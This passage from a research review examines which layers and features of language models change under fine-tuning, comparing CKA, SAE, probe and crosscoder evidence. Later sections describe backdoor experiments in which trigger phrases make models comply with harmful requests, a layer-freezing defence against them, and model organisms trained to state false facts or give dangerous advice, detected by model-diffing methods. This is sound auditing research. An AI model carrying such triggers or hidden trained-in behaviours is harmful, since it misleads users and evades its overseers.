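The slope stayed positive in 10 of 12 cases with sequential blocks. With parallel blocks, Billa counts 2 of 8, treating Pythia's 0.02 as zero. This difference between the designs did not hold in larger models. For causal language modelling under equal-step, Pythia's slope rose from about 0 at 160 million weights to +0.265 at 1.4 billion, while OPT's fell from +0.296 at 125 million to +0.099 at 1.3 billion. Pythia, the parallel model, therefore had the steeper slope at the larger size. Two sizes per family are too few to establish what happens at 7 billion weights or in the largest current models.

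The slope remains without unequal update sizes in BERT and, for language modelling, in GPT-2 and OPT, so unequal update sizes can't fully explain it. They do seem to matter in some cases, such as GPT-2 on SimCSE, where the slope drops from 0.85 to nearly zero without them.

Billa interprets the remaining slopes as a sign of depth structure in the model's own representations, but they could also come from changes accumulating across layers. Later layers' activations also reflect the changes made in all the layers before them, so change could rise with depth even if every layer's weights moved equally and no layer had a special role. Equal-step removes differences in update size but not this accumulation.

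Under the contrastive objectives, early layers in the causal models receive almost no gradient, and Billa suggests that when the control scales their tiny updates up to full size, it mostly amplifies noise. That would explain why the slope collapses there, and it would mean we can infer little about ordinary training from the collapse.

Equal-step also changed the networks more than standard training did. Billa chose the ratio of 0.001 to give about as much total change as standard training, but for Pythia-160m on language modelling, the distances at the seven depths add up to 4.96, compared with 0.98 in the standard run. In some contrastive runs, nearly every layer is close to the maximum distance of 1.41, which leaves little room for a slope across layers.

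Pythia's slope of zero also hides a pattern. The distance was 0.37 at the shallowest depth, 0.96 at a depth of 0.40 and 0.48 at the output. The fitted line was flat because the change was concentrated in the middle.

### Predicting the steepness and the final layer's share

Two of Billa's findings could help someone forecast the depth profile before training. The first involves the distance between the new training objective and the pretraining objective. To compute it, Billa runs 2,000 batches of text through the starting model and records the gradient of each objective with respect to the last layer's activations, which shows how that objective would change the representation. The distance is the Procrustes distance between the two tables of gradients or, in a simpler version, one minus the cosine between the two average gradients.

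Objectives further from pretraining generally produced steeper profiles. Within each of nine models, Billa ranked the four or five objectives by distance from pretraining and by the slope of their profiles. The two rankings correlated positively in eight models with the Procrustes version (p ≈ 0.039) and in all nine with the cosine version (p ≈ 0.004).

Those tests only assess whether each correlation is above zero, and a correlation computed from four or five points is very imprecise. In RWKV, the correlation is just 0.2 by cosine. The Procrustes distances also fall in a narrow range, between 1.1 and the maximum of 1.41 for every new objective. However, the relationship does not depend on including the pretraining objective, whose distance is zero by definition. Across all models together, the correlation is 0.68 with that objective and 0.71 without it.

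The failures occur because the distance measures how different an objective is, but not whether the errors agree with each other or whether the model can learn to reduce them. BERT-base's steepest profile came from next-sentence prediction, in which the model predicts whether one sentence follows another in the original text, even though the distance for this objective was only moderate. BERT's existing output layer answered "yes" for 88% of the pairs when half of them were negative, so most examples produced a similar error signal and pushed the representation the same way. In Mamba, the most distant objective by cosine was filling in hidden spans, yet its profile was about as shallow as the one for ordinary language modelling. A model that reads only from left to right can't use the words after a gap, and Mamba hardly improved at the task.

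Billa also measures how much of the change occurs in the last layer, by adding up 1 − CKA over the seven depths and computing the final layer's share of the total, averaged over objectives and training methods. If change were spread evenly, the share would be 14%. The right-hand column gives the equivalent share by Procrustes distance, calculated from Billa's figures for one standard run on the model's pretraining objective.

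| Model | Type | Share by CKA | Share by Procrustes, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | encoder | 37% | 21% |
| BERT-base | encoder | 41% | 27% |
| Pythia-160m | parallel decoder | 47% | 28% |
| CodeGen-350M | parallel decoder | 56% | 25% |
| BERT-large | encoder | 57% | 37% |
| RWKV | recurrent | 57% | 33% |
| Mamba | state-space | 69% | 42% |
| GPT-2 medium | sequential decoder | 98% | 62% |
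| OPT-125m | sequential decoder | 100% | 56% |

An encoder such as BERT reads the words on both sides of a token, while a decoder such as GPT-2 or OPT reads only the earlier ones. GPT-2 and OPT stand out on both measures. The final layer accounts for 100% of OPT's change by 1 − CKA, but almost half of the change lay outside that layer by Procrustes distance. For small changes, 1 − CKA grows roughly with the square of the Procrustes distance, so it exaggerates the share of the layer that changes most.

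Architecture was a better predictor of this share than the objective. For Pythia and CodeGen it is still only a rough predictor, because the share varied between objectives with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. An auditor could use both findings to decide how far below the output to look. They would help less with ranking layers, because profiles of different steepness can put the layers in the same order.

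Billa trained every model on Wikipedia text and did not test instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, the methods developers use to turn a language model into an assistant.

### Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compares published versions of the same models before and after instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on examples of requests and good answers. The researchers chose Mistral-7B and four OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights because the developers had released versions trained without reinforcement learning.

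The last layers changed most here too. In the 32-billion-parameter model, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 in the final layer. That is a change of about 0.06, measured as 1 − CKA. Billa found a change of 0.60 in GPT-2 after further language modelling on Wikipedia, although the two measurements used different texts. The change also began much later than in BERT, and the first seven eighths of the network were hardly affected.

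CKA subtracts the average activation before comparing, so it can't detect a shift that is the same for every input. Zhao and colleagues measured the shift in the average activation separately. It stayed below 1 unit in most layers, then rose steeply over the last five to more than 12. Some of that increase probably comes from scale, since they also found that activations become much larger near the output.

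They then fine-tuned the models themselves on another dataset and recorded how far the attention weights moved. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the movement rose from about 0.05 in the early layers to over 0.10 in the last, and it correlated at −0.79 with the cosine similarity between the models' activations. This suggests that weights and activations change in the same broad pattern, though two curves that both trend with depth would correlate strongly anyway. The layers that changed most were not the best ones to train. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.5% on grade-school arithmetic with LoRA on only the second fifth of its layers, counting from the input, compared with 28% with LoRA on every layer.

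Li and colleagues also found that four fine-tuned language models changed most in their late layers. Across all their tasks, CKA was lowest in roughly the last tenth of the network, at roughly 0.7 to 0.9.

Reinforcement learning changes activations much less than supervised training does. *PRISM* (2026) compares Granite-3.3, LLaMA-3.1 and Nemotron-H at several stages of training, using 200 prompts from each of three sources. After reinforcement learning, CKA was above 0.998 at every layer in all three models. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports the same contrast using a variant of CKA that compares only each input's nearest neighbours. Models tuned by reinforcement learning scored 0.94 against the original, while supervised models that performed about as well on the new task were much less similar to it.

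When every layer scores above 0.998, a ranking of layers by CKA may reflect mostly measurement noise. Comparing individual features with sparse autoencoders might still reveal important changes that CKA misses. But to predict how much each layer will change, it would help to find out the training method first.

*PRISM* also covers mid-training, in which developers continue training a model on selected data before reinforcement learning. Mid-training changed the representations more, and in different places. Granite's largest change was in its output layer on arithmetic problems. LLaMA changed most on general web text, while Nemotron-H changed across a wide band of its later middle layers. *PRISM* attributes the differences to what each model had already learned in pretraining. If that is right, the starting model contains information useful for predicting where changes will occur, but nobody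 has yet used it to make a forecast.

### Robot control, images and medicine

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers usually make them by fine-tuning a model that already handles images and text. Movements are a new kind of output for that model, so one might expect its last layers to change a lot.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) compares OpenVLA, which outputs movements as discrete tokens, with OpenVLA-OFT, a version trained to output continuous numbers. Grant and colleagues gave both models the same images from four sets of simulated tasks and computed the cosine similarity between the models' average activations at each layer. The similarity was above 0.999 in layers 1 to 15, fell gradually from 0.997 to 0.980 over layers 16 to 28, and was between 0.917 and 0.938 in layer 31, the last.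 They conclude that fine-tuning reshaped the final third of the network, though most of the fall came in the last three layers.

Much of this may be due to the new output format. Versions of OpenVLA-OFT trained on different sets of tasks were more alike, with cosines of 0.973 to 0.992 in the last layer. Merchant and colleagues noticed something similar in BERT, whose output layer was especially sensitive to the form of the answer. A forecaster could know the output format in advance without measuring any activations.

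The change in a robot model can be far larger. In *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026), after fine-tuning with the standard method of imitating demonstrations, CKA on text tokens fell with depth, down to 0.34 at layer 24. Adding a training term that keeps each layer's text representations close to the original ones raised the average CKA to 0.95. Both runs started from the same model, so a forecast made from that model alone would have been badly wrong for at least one of them.

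Llama 3.2 Vision, a 40-layer model that accepts images, does not follow this pattern at all. *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* (2026) describes fine-tuning it to estimate the depth of floodwater from photographs. The largest changes were in layers 13 to 22, with the lowest CKA, 0.395, at layer 17. The result covers only one model and one task, and the measurement failed for the first three layers. Still, together with Pythia's humps, it shows that activations can change most in the middle of a network and then become more like the original model's in later layers.

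Results for medical language models are more mixed. In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) studied MLP neurons in the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5 families, using 100 million tokens of medical articles for each model. They marked each neuron as on or off, wrote each layer as a string of ones and zeros, and counted the edits needed to turn the starting model's string into the tuned model's.

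The strings differed little at any depth, and the three families had no common trend. In Llama, the difference stayed low until the final layers and then rose sharply. In Qwen, it went up and down throughout the network. In Phi, it spiked early, then rose gradually and fell at the end. Only Llama clearly resembles the profile that Billa and Zhao et al. found.

The measure may account for some of this. A neuron that stays on but doubles in strength counts as unchanged. The edit count also allows insertions and deletions, which make no sense for neurons with fixed positions. The strings 101010 and 010101 differ at all six positions, but two edits turn one into the other. The edit count can therefore understate the difference between two models, by different amounts in different layers. The measure also uses neurons rather than the residual stream, which accumulates changes from one layer to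 the next. Computing CKA on the residual streams of these medical models would help show whether the irregular profiles come from the training or from the measure.

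## Changes found by probes, sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

CKA and Procrustes distance give a single number for a whole layer. Probes, sparse autoencoders and crosscoders give more detail about what changed inside it, but their results often differ from those of the whole-layer measures, and from each other, on where a model changed. All of these methods need the fine-tuned model, so they can't predict where changes will occur. They can be used to check a prediction afterwards, but the same prediction can score well by one method and badly by another.

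### A gap between activations and features

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned a separate copy of Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model with 26 layers, on each of four tasks. MultiNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic) and WildJailbreak (refusing harmful requests) had 2,000 training examples each. The fourth task, calling software tools, had only 50.

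After every 400 training examples, Chopra ran held-out examples of the task through the model and recorded the activations at layers 7, 13 and 22. Chopra then computed the cosine between each token's activation before and after fine-tuning, averaged over tokens. Chopra also passed both activations through a fixed SAE that Google had trained on the starting model, and computed the cosine between the two lists of feature strengths. The table gives the results at the end of training for the largest SAE, which has 262,144 features. Each cell lists the similarity of the activations, then the similarity of the features.

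| Task | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 / 0.874 | 0.992 / 0.830 | 0.960 / 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 / 0.894 | 0.993 / 0.909 | 0.968 / 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 / 0.898 | 0.996 / 0.883 | 0.980 / 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 / 0.949 | 0.995 / 0.957 | 0.976 / 0.873 |

The activations never fall below 0.960, while the features fall as low as 0.557. (The paper's introduction gives 0.509 for that last figure and doesn't explain the difference.)

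Activations change more in deeper layers on all four tasks, which is the usual pattern. Features also change most at layer 22, but on GSM8K and tool calling they change more at layer 7 than at layer 13. On those two tasks, ranking the three layers by depth alone would give ρ = 1 against the activation ranking and ρ = 0.5 against the feature ranking.

On MultiNLI, the ranking of layers by how much their features changed also shifted during training. After 400 examples, layer 7 had changed more than layer 13 (0.909 against 0.924, where lower means more change), but by 800 examples layer 13 had changed more. A forecast that copied the ranking from a 400-example trial run would have ranked these two layers in the wrong order.

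### Whether the SAE exaggerates

Chopra concludes that the stable activations hide a large change in meaning. Part of the gap comes from how cosine similarity relates to distance. If two vectors have the same length and a cosine of c, the difference between them is √(2(1 − c)) times that length. The activations' cosine of 0.960 therefore means a difference of about 28%, and the features' cosine of 0.557 means about 94%. Relative to their size, the features moved roughly three times as far as the activations, a smaller gap than the two cosines suggest.

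The rest of the gap could be real. If every activation has a large component that never changes, and fine-tuning turns (10, 1) into (10, −1), the cosine similarity between them is 0.98 even though the second component has changed sign. Chopra's SAEs subtract a constant vector before computing the features, which can remove much of the unchanging component and expose the reversal.

But the SAE could also create much of the gap. In these SAEs, a feature has a strength of zero unless its score exceeds a learned threshold. Take five features with a threshold of 5, and suppose fine-tuning shifts four of the scores by just 0.2:

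| | Scores | Feature strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 10, 5.1, 5.1, 4.9, 4.9 | 10, 5.1, 5.1, 0, 0 |
| After | 10, 4.9, 4.9, 5.1, 5.1 | 10, 0, 0, 5.1, 5.1 |

The cosine between the two sets of scores is 0.9996, but the cosine between the feature strengths is only 0.66.

Sparse codes can also amplify some kinds of change more than others. *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions* (2022) reports that, for the same amount of pixel change, sparse codes for images respond more to slightly distorting an image than to replacing it with another. If SAEs on language models behave similarly, they might exaggerate the effect of fine-tuning more in some layers than in others, which would alter both the measured size of the change and the ranking of layers by how much they changed.

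A simple control would help to separate the two explanations. A researcher could add random shifts to the starting model's activations, each as large as the shift that fine-tuning caused, and pass the result through the same SAE. If the feature similarity also fell to about 0.56, the low figure would be little evidence of an effect specific to fine-tuning. Chopra did not run this control. A similar experiment pushed the starting model's activations along the main directions of the fine-tuning change and counted the features that switched on or off, but it did not compare the results with those of random pushes.

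Measuring how well the SAE reconstructs the tuned model's activations would also help. SAEs can do this well even after considerable changes to a model. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), zeroing half of Gemma 3 1B's weights with the Wanda pruning method raised the variance left unexplained by the official SAE from 1.1% to only 2.4%. A 2024 post, *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, found that SAEs trained on the base versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B worked about as well on the chat versions as SAEs trained directly on them. The exceptions were Gemma v1 2B and a few unusually large activations, such as those on the first token.

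An SAE that reconstructs activations well could still exaggerate a change, because different sets of features can rebuild nearly the same vector. Reconstruction scores can also be misleading. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a few extremely large activations distort the usual measure of variance explained, so an SAE can score well without describing the ordinary activations well.

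Layer 22 changed the most of the three layers by both of Chopra's measures, which makes this the safest result for now. The figure of 0.557 shows that the features changed, but not that fine-tuning changed them more than any other shift of the same size would have.

### Which features changed

Chopra also reports that safety training, unlike the other tasks, mostly affects early layers. The evidence is a count of features that switched on or off. For WildJailbreak, the count was 30 at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, while the other tasks had at least as many at layer 22 as at layer 7.

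These counts reflect how many directions of change Chopra selected in each layer, not how many features changed there. Chopra selected the directions that switched unusually many features, then listed the top ten features for each. WildJailbreak had three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, so its counts are 30 and 10. WildJailbreak's largest change was at layer 22 by both similarity measures, so an auditor should not conclude from this result that checking early layers alone is enough for safety training.

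The kinds of features on the list are also uncertain. Chopra used a language model to categorize them and found that 40% (four out of ten) of the features that switched at layer 22 on MultiNLI, a task that involves no code, were for computer code. On tool calling, the share of features at layer 22 unrelated to the task fell from 42.5% with the smallest SAE to 12% with the largest.

Even two SAEs of the same size would give different lists of features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that about 70% of features differ between two SAEs trained on the same model and data from different random seeds. A forecast of individual features therefore has to use the same SAE that is used to check it.

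### When behaviour changes and probes do not

*Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the opposite of Chopra's result. Fine-tuning improved the model's answers considerably, but probes detected almost no change in its internal representations.

One study tested Qwen3-VL 8B, which accepts images and text, on simple diagrams of five labelled shapes joined by arrows. The questions covered 11 properties, such as the colour of shape A or the direction of the arrow between A and B. At first the model got the direction right only 53.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Linear probes could still read the direction from its activations with better-than-chance accuracy.

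The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 4,900 diagrams using rank-4 LoRA. In one version they trained only the language model, and in the other they also trained the vision encoder, which turns the image into vectors.

| Property | Before | Language model trained | Both parts trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of A | 95.5% | 99.0% | 93.5% |
| Number of arrows leaving A | 40.6% | 66.0% | 68.3% |
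| Direction of the arrow between A and B | 53.9% | 70.8% | 72.7% |
| Whether a path leads from A to B | 55.9% | 59.1% | 68.0% |

When Yoshida and colleagues repeated the probing on the tuned models, accuracy at each layer and the image positions where the probes worked best were largely unchanged. In the first version, the vision encoder was frozen, so it can't have started to supply better information. They suggest that fine-tuning mainly taught the language model to use information it already had.

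They also acknowledge that their linear probes may have missed important changes in later, nonlinear steps. A rank-4 correction may also be too small to reorganise the representation. A new probe trained on the tuned model can find the information even when fine-tuning has moved it to a different direction, because a retrained probe, like CKA, ignores rotation. Applying the old probe to the tuned model would better test whether the information had moved.

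Probing the starting model may not predict where fine-tuning will change it. Probes show where information is available, but fine-tuning may change the computation that uses it, which could be in another layer. Probes also don't show which layers currently use the information. Yoshida and colleagues found that, at the language model's first layer, replacing activations at positions where probes could identify A's shape lowered accuracy by 52 points more than replacing activations at random positions. At layer 35 there was no difference, although information in the image positions remained readable throughout the language model.

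Probes might do better at predicting which part of a model needs training. In the vision encoder, probes did poorly on the five properties that involve a pair of shapes. Training the encoder too made the model more accurate on all five of these properties, but on only one of the other six. This is at most weak evidence, because the gain was less than two percentage points for four of the five.

### How crosscoders identify new features

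A probe tests only for information that the researcher thought to look for. A crosscoder instead learns a list of features from the activations of both the base and fine-tuned models. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in 2024. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined how reliable its results are.

For each input, the crosscoder computes a single strength fⱼ for each feature j. It then uses these strengths to rebuild both activations, with a separate set of directions for each model:

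starting model's activation ≈ Σ fⱼ sⱼ + constant

tuned model's activation ≈ Σ fⱼ tⱼ + constant

Here sⱼ is the feature's direction in the starting model and tⱼ is its direction in the tuned model. If a feature has no role in the starting model, sⱼ should shrink to zero. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two directions:

Δ = ½ · [1 + (‖tⱼ‖ − ‖sⱼ‖) / max(‖tⱼ‖, ‖sⱼ‖)]

Δ is 0.5 when the lengths are equal and 1 when the feature exists only in the tuned model. Minder and colleagues classify features with Δ above 0.9 as tuned-only.

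The original crosscoder limits the number of active features with a penalty proportional to fⱼ(‖sⱼ‖ + ‖tⱼ‖). Minder and colleagues show two ways this penalty can make a feature look new when the starting model already had it.

A crosscoder can make a concept that both models share look new to the tuned model, through an effect called complete shrinkage. Suppose the concept is ten times weaker in the starting model, so its ideal direction has length 0.1 there and 1 in the tuned model. With fⱼ fixed at 1 and a penalty of 0.2 per unit of length, the crosscoder minimises (0.1 − s)² + 0.2s for the starting model, which gives a length s of 0. The same calculation for the tuned model gives 0.9, so Δ is 1 and the feature appears to be entirely new.

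The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two features, one for each model. A shared feature with two directions of length 1 adds fⱼ(1 + 1) = 2fⱼ to the penalty. Two separate features with one such direction each add fⱼ + fⱼ, the same amount, so the penalty does not prevent the split. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one from each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

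A test for these errors finds the multiple of a tuned-only feature that best fits the starting model's activations, does the same for the tuned model, and divides the first multiple by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it. Applying the test separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its reconstruction error distinguishes decoupling from shrinkage.

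The researchers compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 13. The original crosscoder produced 3,176 tuned-only features, most of which failed the test. They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest features across a batch of inputs. Most of the tuned-only features from this crosscoder passed the test.

To check whether these features affect behaviour, they added selected features to the raw model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how closely the output matched the real chat model's. For the first nine response tokens they tested, the half of the selected BatchTopK features with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap, and the half with the lowest closed 6%. With the original crosscoder, Δ did not distinguish the features that affected the output.

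The BatchTopK crosscoder still misses much of the information about the chat model's behaviour. Adding all of its features closed 78% of the gap over those early tokens but only 59% over whole responses. Over whole responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder did not reconstruct contained at least as much of this information as the features did.

About 40% of the tuned-only features were active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Replacing the raw model's activations with the chat model's on those tokens alone worked about as well as adding the best half of the features. Chat tuning had therefore concentrated much of its effect at a few token positions. A forecast by layer or neuron would not show this.

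The most serious limitation of crosscoders for forecasting is that they cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different inputs. A forecaster could reasonably hope to predict the second kind of change by examining the starting model, but the crosscoder results used to check the forecast group both kinds together.

### Crosscoders for small changes

Crosscoders have trouble detecting the changes made by narrow fine-tuning. They are trained mainly to reconstruct activations accurately, and most of what they reconstruct is common to both models. A small change contributes so little to the total reconstruction error that the crosscoder may not give it a feature.

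One alternative is a "differential" SAE, described in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026). Its input is the tuned model's activation minus the starting model's, which removes what the two have in common. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes another method, in which researchers take an SAE for the starting model and train it further in stages: on the starting model with the fine-tuning texts, on the tuned model with ordinary texts, and finally on the tuned model with the fine-tuning texts. Features that appear only in the last stage probably come from fine-tuning rather than just from the unfamiliar text.

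In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) modify the crosscoder to emphasize differences between the original and fine-tuned models. They reserve 20% of the features for what the models share and add a second objective, predicting the difference between the two models' activations using only the other 80%. They also have each model answer 100,000 prompts, then run both models on all the answers, because the answers reflect what fine-tuning changed.

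Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten model organisms, which are models trained to have a known peculiarity. Some stated falsehoods about baking or an abortion referendum as fact, and others gave dangerous financial or medical advice. One expressed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers. The researchers counted a success if at least one feature matched the peculiarity and could strengthen or weaken it through steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the activations.

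Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. A crosscoder with designated shared features but no objective for differences succeeded on six. Ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five, depending on the setting and which of the paper's two counts one uses.

Kassem and colleagues counted misses here, although they describe the result as a false-positive rate of zero. A false positive usually means a feature that the method selects but that is unrelated to the peculiarity. They examined the top three features for each model and report that in most cases only the first had a consistent effect, so false positives in this sense were common.

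A better test for false positives compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the method found no strong differences between them. On a scale where 0.5 means a feature is equally strong in both models, every feature outside the shared 20% fell between 0.492 and 0.506.

Several of the directions also worked when added to the starting model. Adding the baking direction made that model endorse the false claim that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, which it normally rejected. This is somewhat encouraging for forecasting because it suggests that fine-tuning used directions that already had an effect.

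Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve some crosscoder features for each model by fixing those features' directions in the other model at zero. In artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model, this method found more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did, but usually produced more false positives.

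They then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. In every run, they found a Qwen feature for agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives. In a test with three random seeds, they found a Llama feature for American exceptionalism with only two of the seeds. Most of the features exclusive to one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour.

These models were trained separately, and Jiralerspong and Bricken report that the method can work poorly when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other. The method also makes these features exclusive to one model by design, so finding one in the tuned model's section is not evidence that fine-tuning created it. A forecaster would want an independent check before scoring predictions against it.

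### What the first few tokens reveal

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) used a much simpler method that needs no SAE. They ran 10,000 ordinary texts, all unrelated to the fine-tuning, through the starting and tuned models. At each of the first five token positions, they computed the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations and averaged it across the texts.

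The Activation Difference Lens has two main ways of interpreting the average difference between the activations of the original and tuned models. The first, Patchscope, inserts the difference into a prompt that leads the model to repeat a token, and records which tokens the model predicts. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks" and "investments". The second adds a multiple of the difference to the tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated questions. With this addition, a model trained on false baking facts wrote about baking cakes when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

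The researchers applied the method to 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They gave the results to an AI agent, GPT-5, which had to work out what each organism had been trained to do. It could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. A second language model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5, where 2 generally meant it had found the broad topic and higher grades required specific details.

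| Information given to the agent | Grade 2 or above | Grade 4 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The agent did about as well when the researchers compared the tuned model with the pretrained model instead of the chat model. The effects of narrow fine-tuning were still recognisable among all the changes from chat training.

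Kassem and colleagues report that Delta-Crosscoder, without letting a grader question the models, gave it about as much information as the Activation Difference Lens did, except on the model that preferred cats, where the Activation Difference Lens did better.

CKA ignores a shift that is the same for every input, so an auditor who used only CKA might conclude that the middle layer had barely changed, even though its average activation revealed the subject of the training data.

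Minder, Slocum and colleagues think the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can reduce its loss by favouring baking in every context. To test this, they replaced the component of the tuned model's activations along the shift with the starting model's values. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models, while the loss on ordinary text fell in the Qwen and Llama models, as expected from overfitting.

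In the third model, Gemma 3 1B, the loss on ordinary text rose slightly. Replacing activations along other directions also did more damage than in the other two models. The researchers attribute this to a substantial divergence between the starting and tuned representations. Chopra fine-tuned the same model, so this gives some support to the view that its representations really changed despite their high cosines, although the training data was different.

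Minder, Slocum and colleagues warn that model organisms may be poor stand-ins for ordinary fine-tuned models. Broad chat tuning left little or no readable trace, and more realistic training on a specialised subject left a weaker trace than model organisms had. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning texts greatly reduced the trace in model organisms. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2. The models, especially Llama, also learned the false facts less well when the extra text was added. A forecasting method that works only on model organisms may therefore have been tested on unusually easy cases.

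A forecaster who predicts changes to individual features, usually from the training data, has to name those features before fine-tuning begins. A crosscoder's features don't exist until researchers have both models. An SAE trained on the starting model is available in advance, so Chopra's approach is more practical for scoring these forecasts, provided that someone first measures how much the SAE responds to a random shift of the same size.

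## Forecasts made from the starting model alone

The strongest case for forecasting from the starting model alone is Liu and colleagues' claim that fine-tuning affects the same layers of a model whatever the training data. Research on reinforcement learning suggests that something similar may be true of individual weights.

### Layers that differ from their neighbours

Liu and colleagues studied five chat models with about 3 to 13 billion weights. They ran a set of texts through each model and recorded the last token's activation at every layer. A layer's score is its average CKA with the k layers on either side:

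δ(ℓ) = (1/2k) Σ CKA(layer ℓ, layer ℓ + j), for j from −k to k, leaving out 0

This method compares layers within one model, so it requires no fine-tuning. With k = 2, the score for layer 12 averages its similarity to layers 10, 11, 13 and 14. A low score means the representation is changing quickly at that depth. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model, the main shift came between layers 8 and 14, and little changed from layer to layer after the 15th. Different texts gave similar curves.

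The researchers then fine-tuned each model separately on five datasets: two of general instructions (Alpaca and Dolly), one of arithmetic (GSM8K) and two of question answering (BoolQ and OpenBookQA). Afterwards they put the starting model's weights back into five neighbouring layers at a time and measured the test loss. If the forecast works, the loss is highest where δ is lowest, so a perfect forecast scores −1.

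| Starting model | Average correlation | Range over the datasets |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | −0.85 | −0.84 to −0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | −0.85 | −0.81 to −0.90 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.87 | −0.72 to −0.97 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | −0.78 | −0.51 to −0.96 |
| Phi-3-mini | −0.66 | −0.53 to −0.80 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, raw | −0.16 | −0.31 to 0.15 |

These scores are high for the chat models, since the loss rankings from two different datasets on the same chat model had an average correlation of 0.61 to 0.87, depending on the model. The forecast was therefore about as accurate as reusing the ranking from an earlier fine-tune on other data.

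### Training or freezing the forecast layers

Liu and colleagues also tried two uses for the forecast. In one, they compared training only the five layers of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat with the lowest δ to training only the five with the highest. Over the first 50 steps, training the low-δ layers gave a lower test loss on both datasets, close to that of full fine-tuning.

The other use was a defence against backdoors, which are hidden trigger phrases that make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The researchers fine-tuned three models on 107 harmful instructions, half of them with a trigger and a harmful answer. They froze five layers and counted the models' answers that GPT-4 gave the worst harmfulness score.

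| Model | Nothing frozen | High-δ layers frozen | Low-δ layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 35.0% | 17.7% | 9.0% |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 22.0% | 12.7% | 2.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 74.3% | 51.7% | 42.7% |
| Phi-3-mini, second trigger | 67.7% | 46.7% | 16.3% |

Freezing the low-δ layers worked best every time. Freezing the high-δ layers also cut the success rate by about a third to a half, although Liu and colleagues describe it as ineffective. Much of the benefit therefore came from freezing five layers, regardless of which ones.

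Both tests compare layers at the two extremes of δ. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, that largely means comparing middle layers with late ones, so choosing five middle layers by number might have worked equally well. Neither test included that method, or five random layers, as a baseline.

### How well a simpler rule might do

Liu and colleagues also report no baseline that uses only depth for the main experiment, and such a baseline could be hard to beat. Suppose that in a 32-layer model the loss after swapping peaks at layer 12 and falls steadily on either side. Over layers 3 to 30, roughly the range Liu and colleagues used, the rule "earlier layers matter more" would have a rank correlation of 0.69 with that loss.

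The loss curve for LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct has a different shape from those for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, so one fixed rule would not suit every model, which counts in favour of δ. The group size, k, also matters. For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the correlations were −0.70 on BoolQ and −0.64 on GSM8K with k = 1, and −0.84 on both with k = 2. Larger groups smooth both curves, which may explain some of the improvement.

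The low-δ layers change the representation more than other layers do, so swapping their weights may raise the loss because the model is sensitive to any disturbance there. Adding random changes, as large as those from fine-tuning, to each group of layers in the starting model would test this. If the loss rose most at the same layers, δ would be predicting where the model is easily disrupted, regardless of what fine-tuning did there. Liu and colleagues did not report this control.

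### Chat models and raw models

The forecast nearly fails for the raw LLaMA-2-7B model, which has the same architecture as LLaMA-2-7B-Chat but no chat training. Because the method can fail, the high scores elsewhere are not just a product of smooth curves. This result also casts doubt on the idea that the pattern comes from the architecture or from pretraining.

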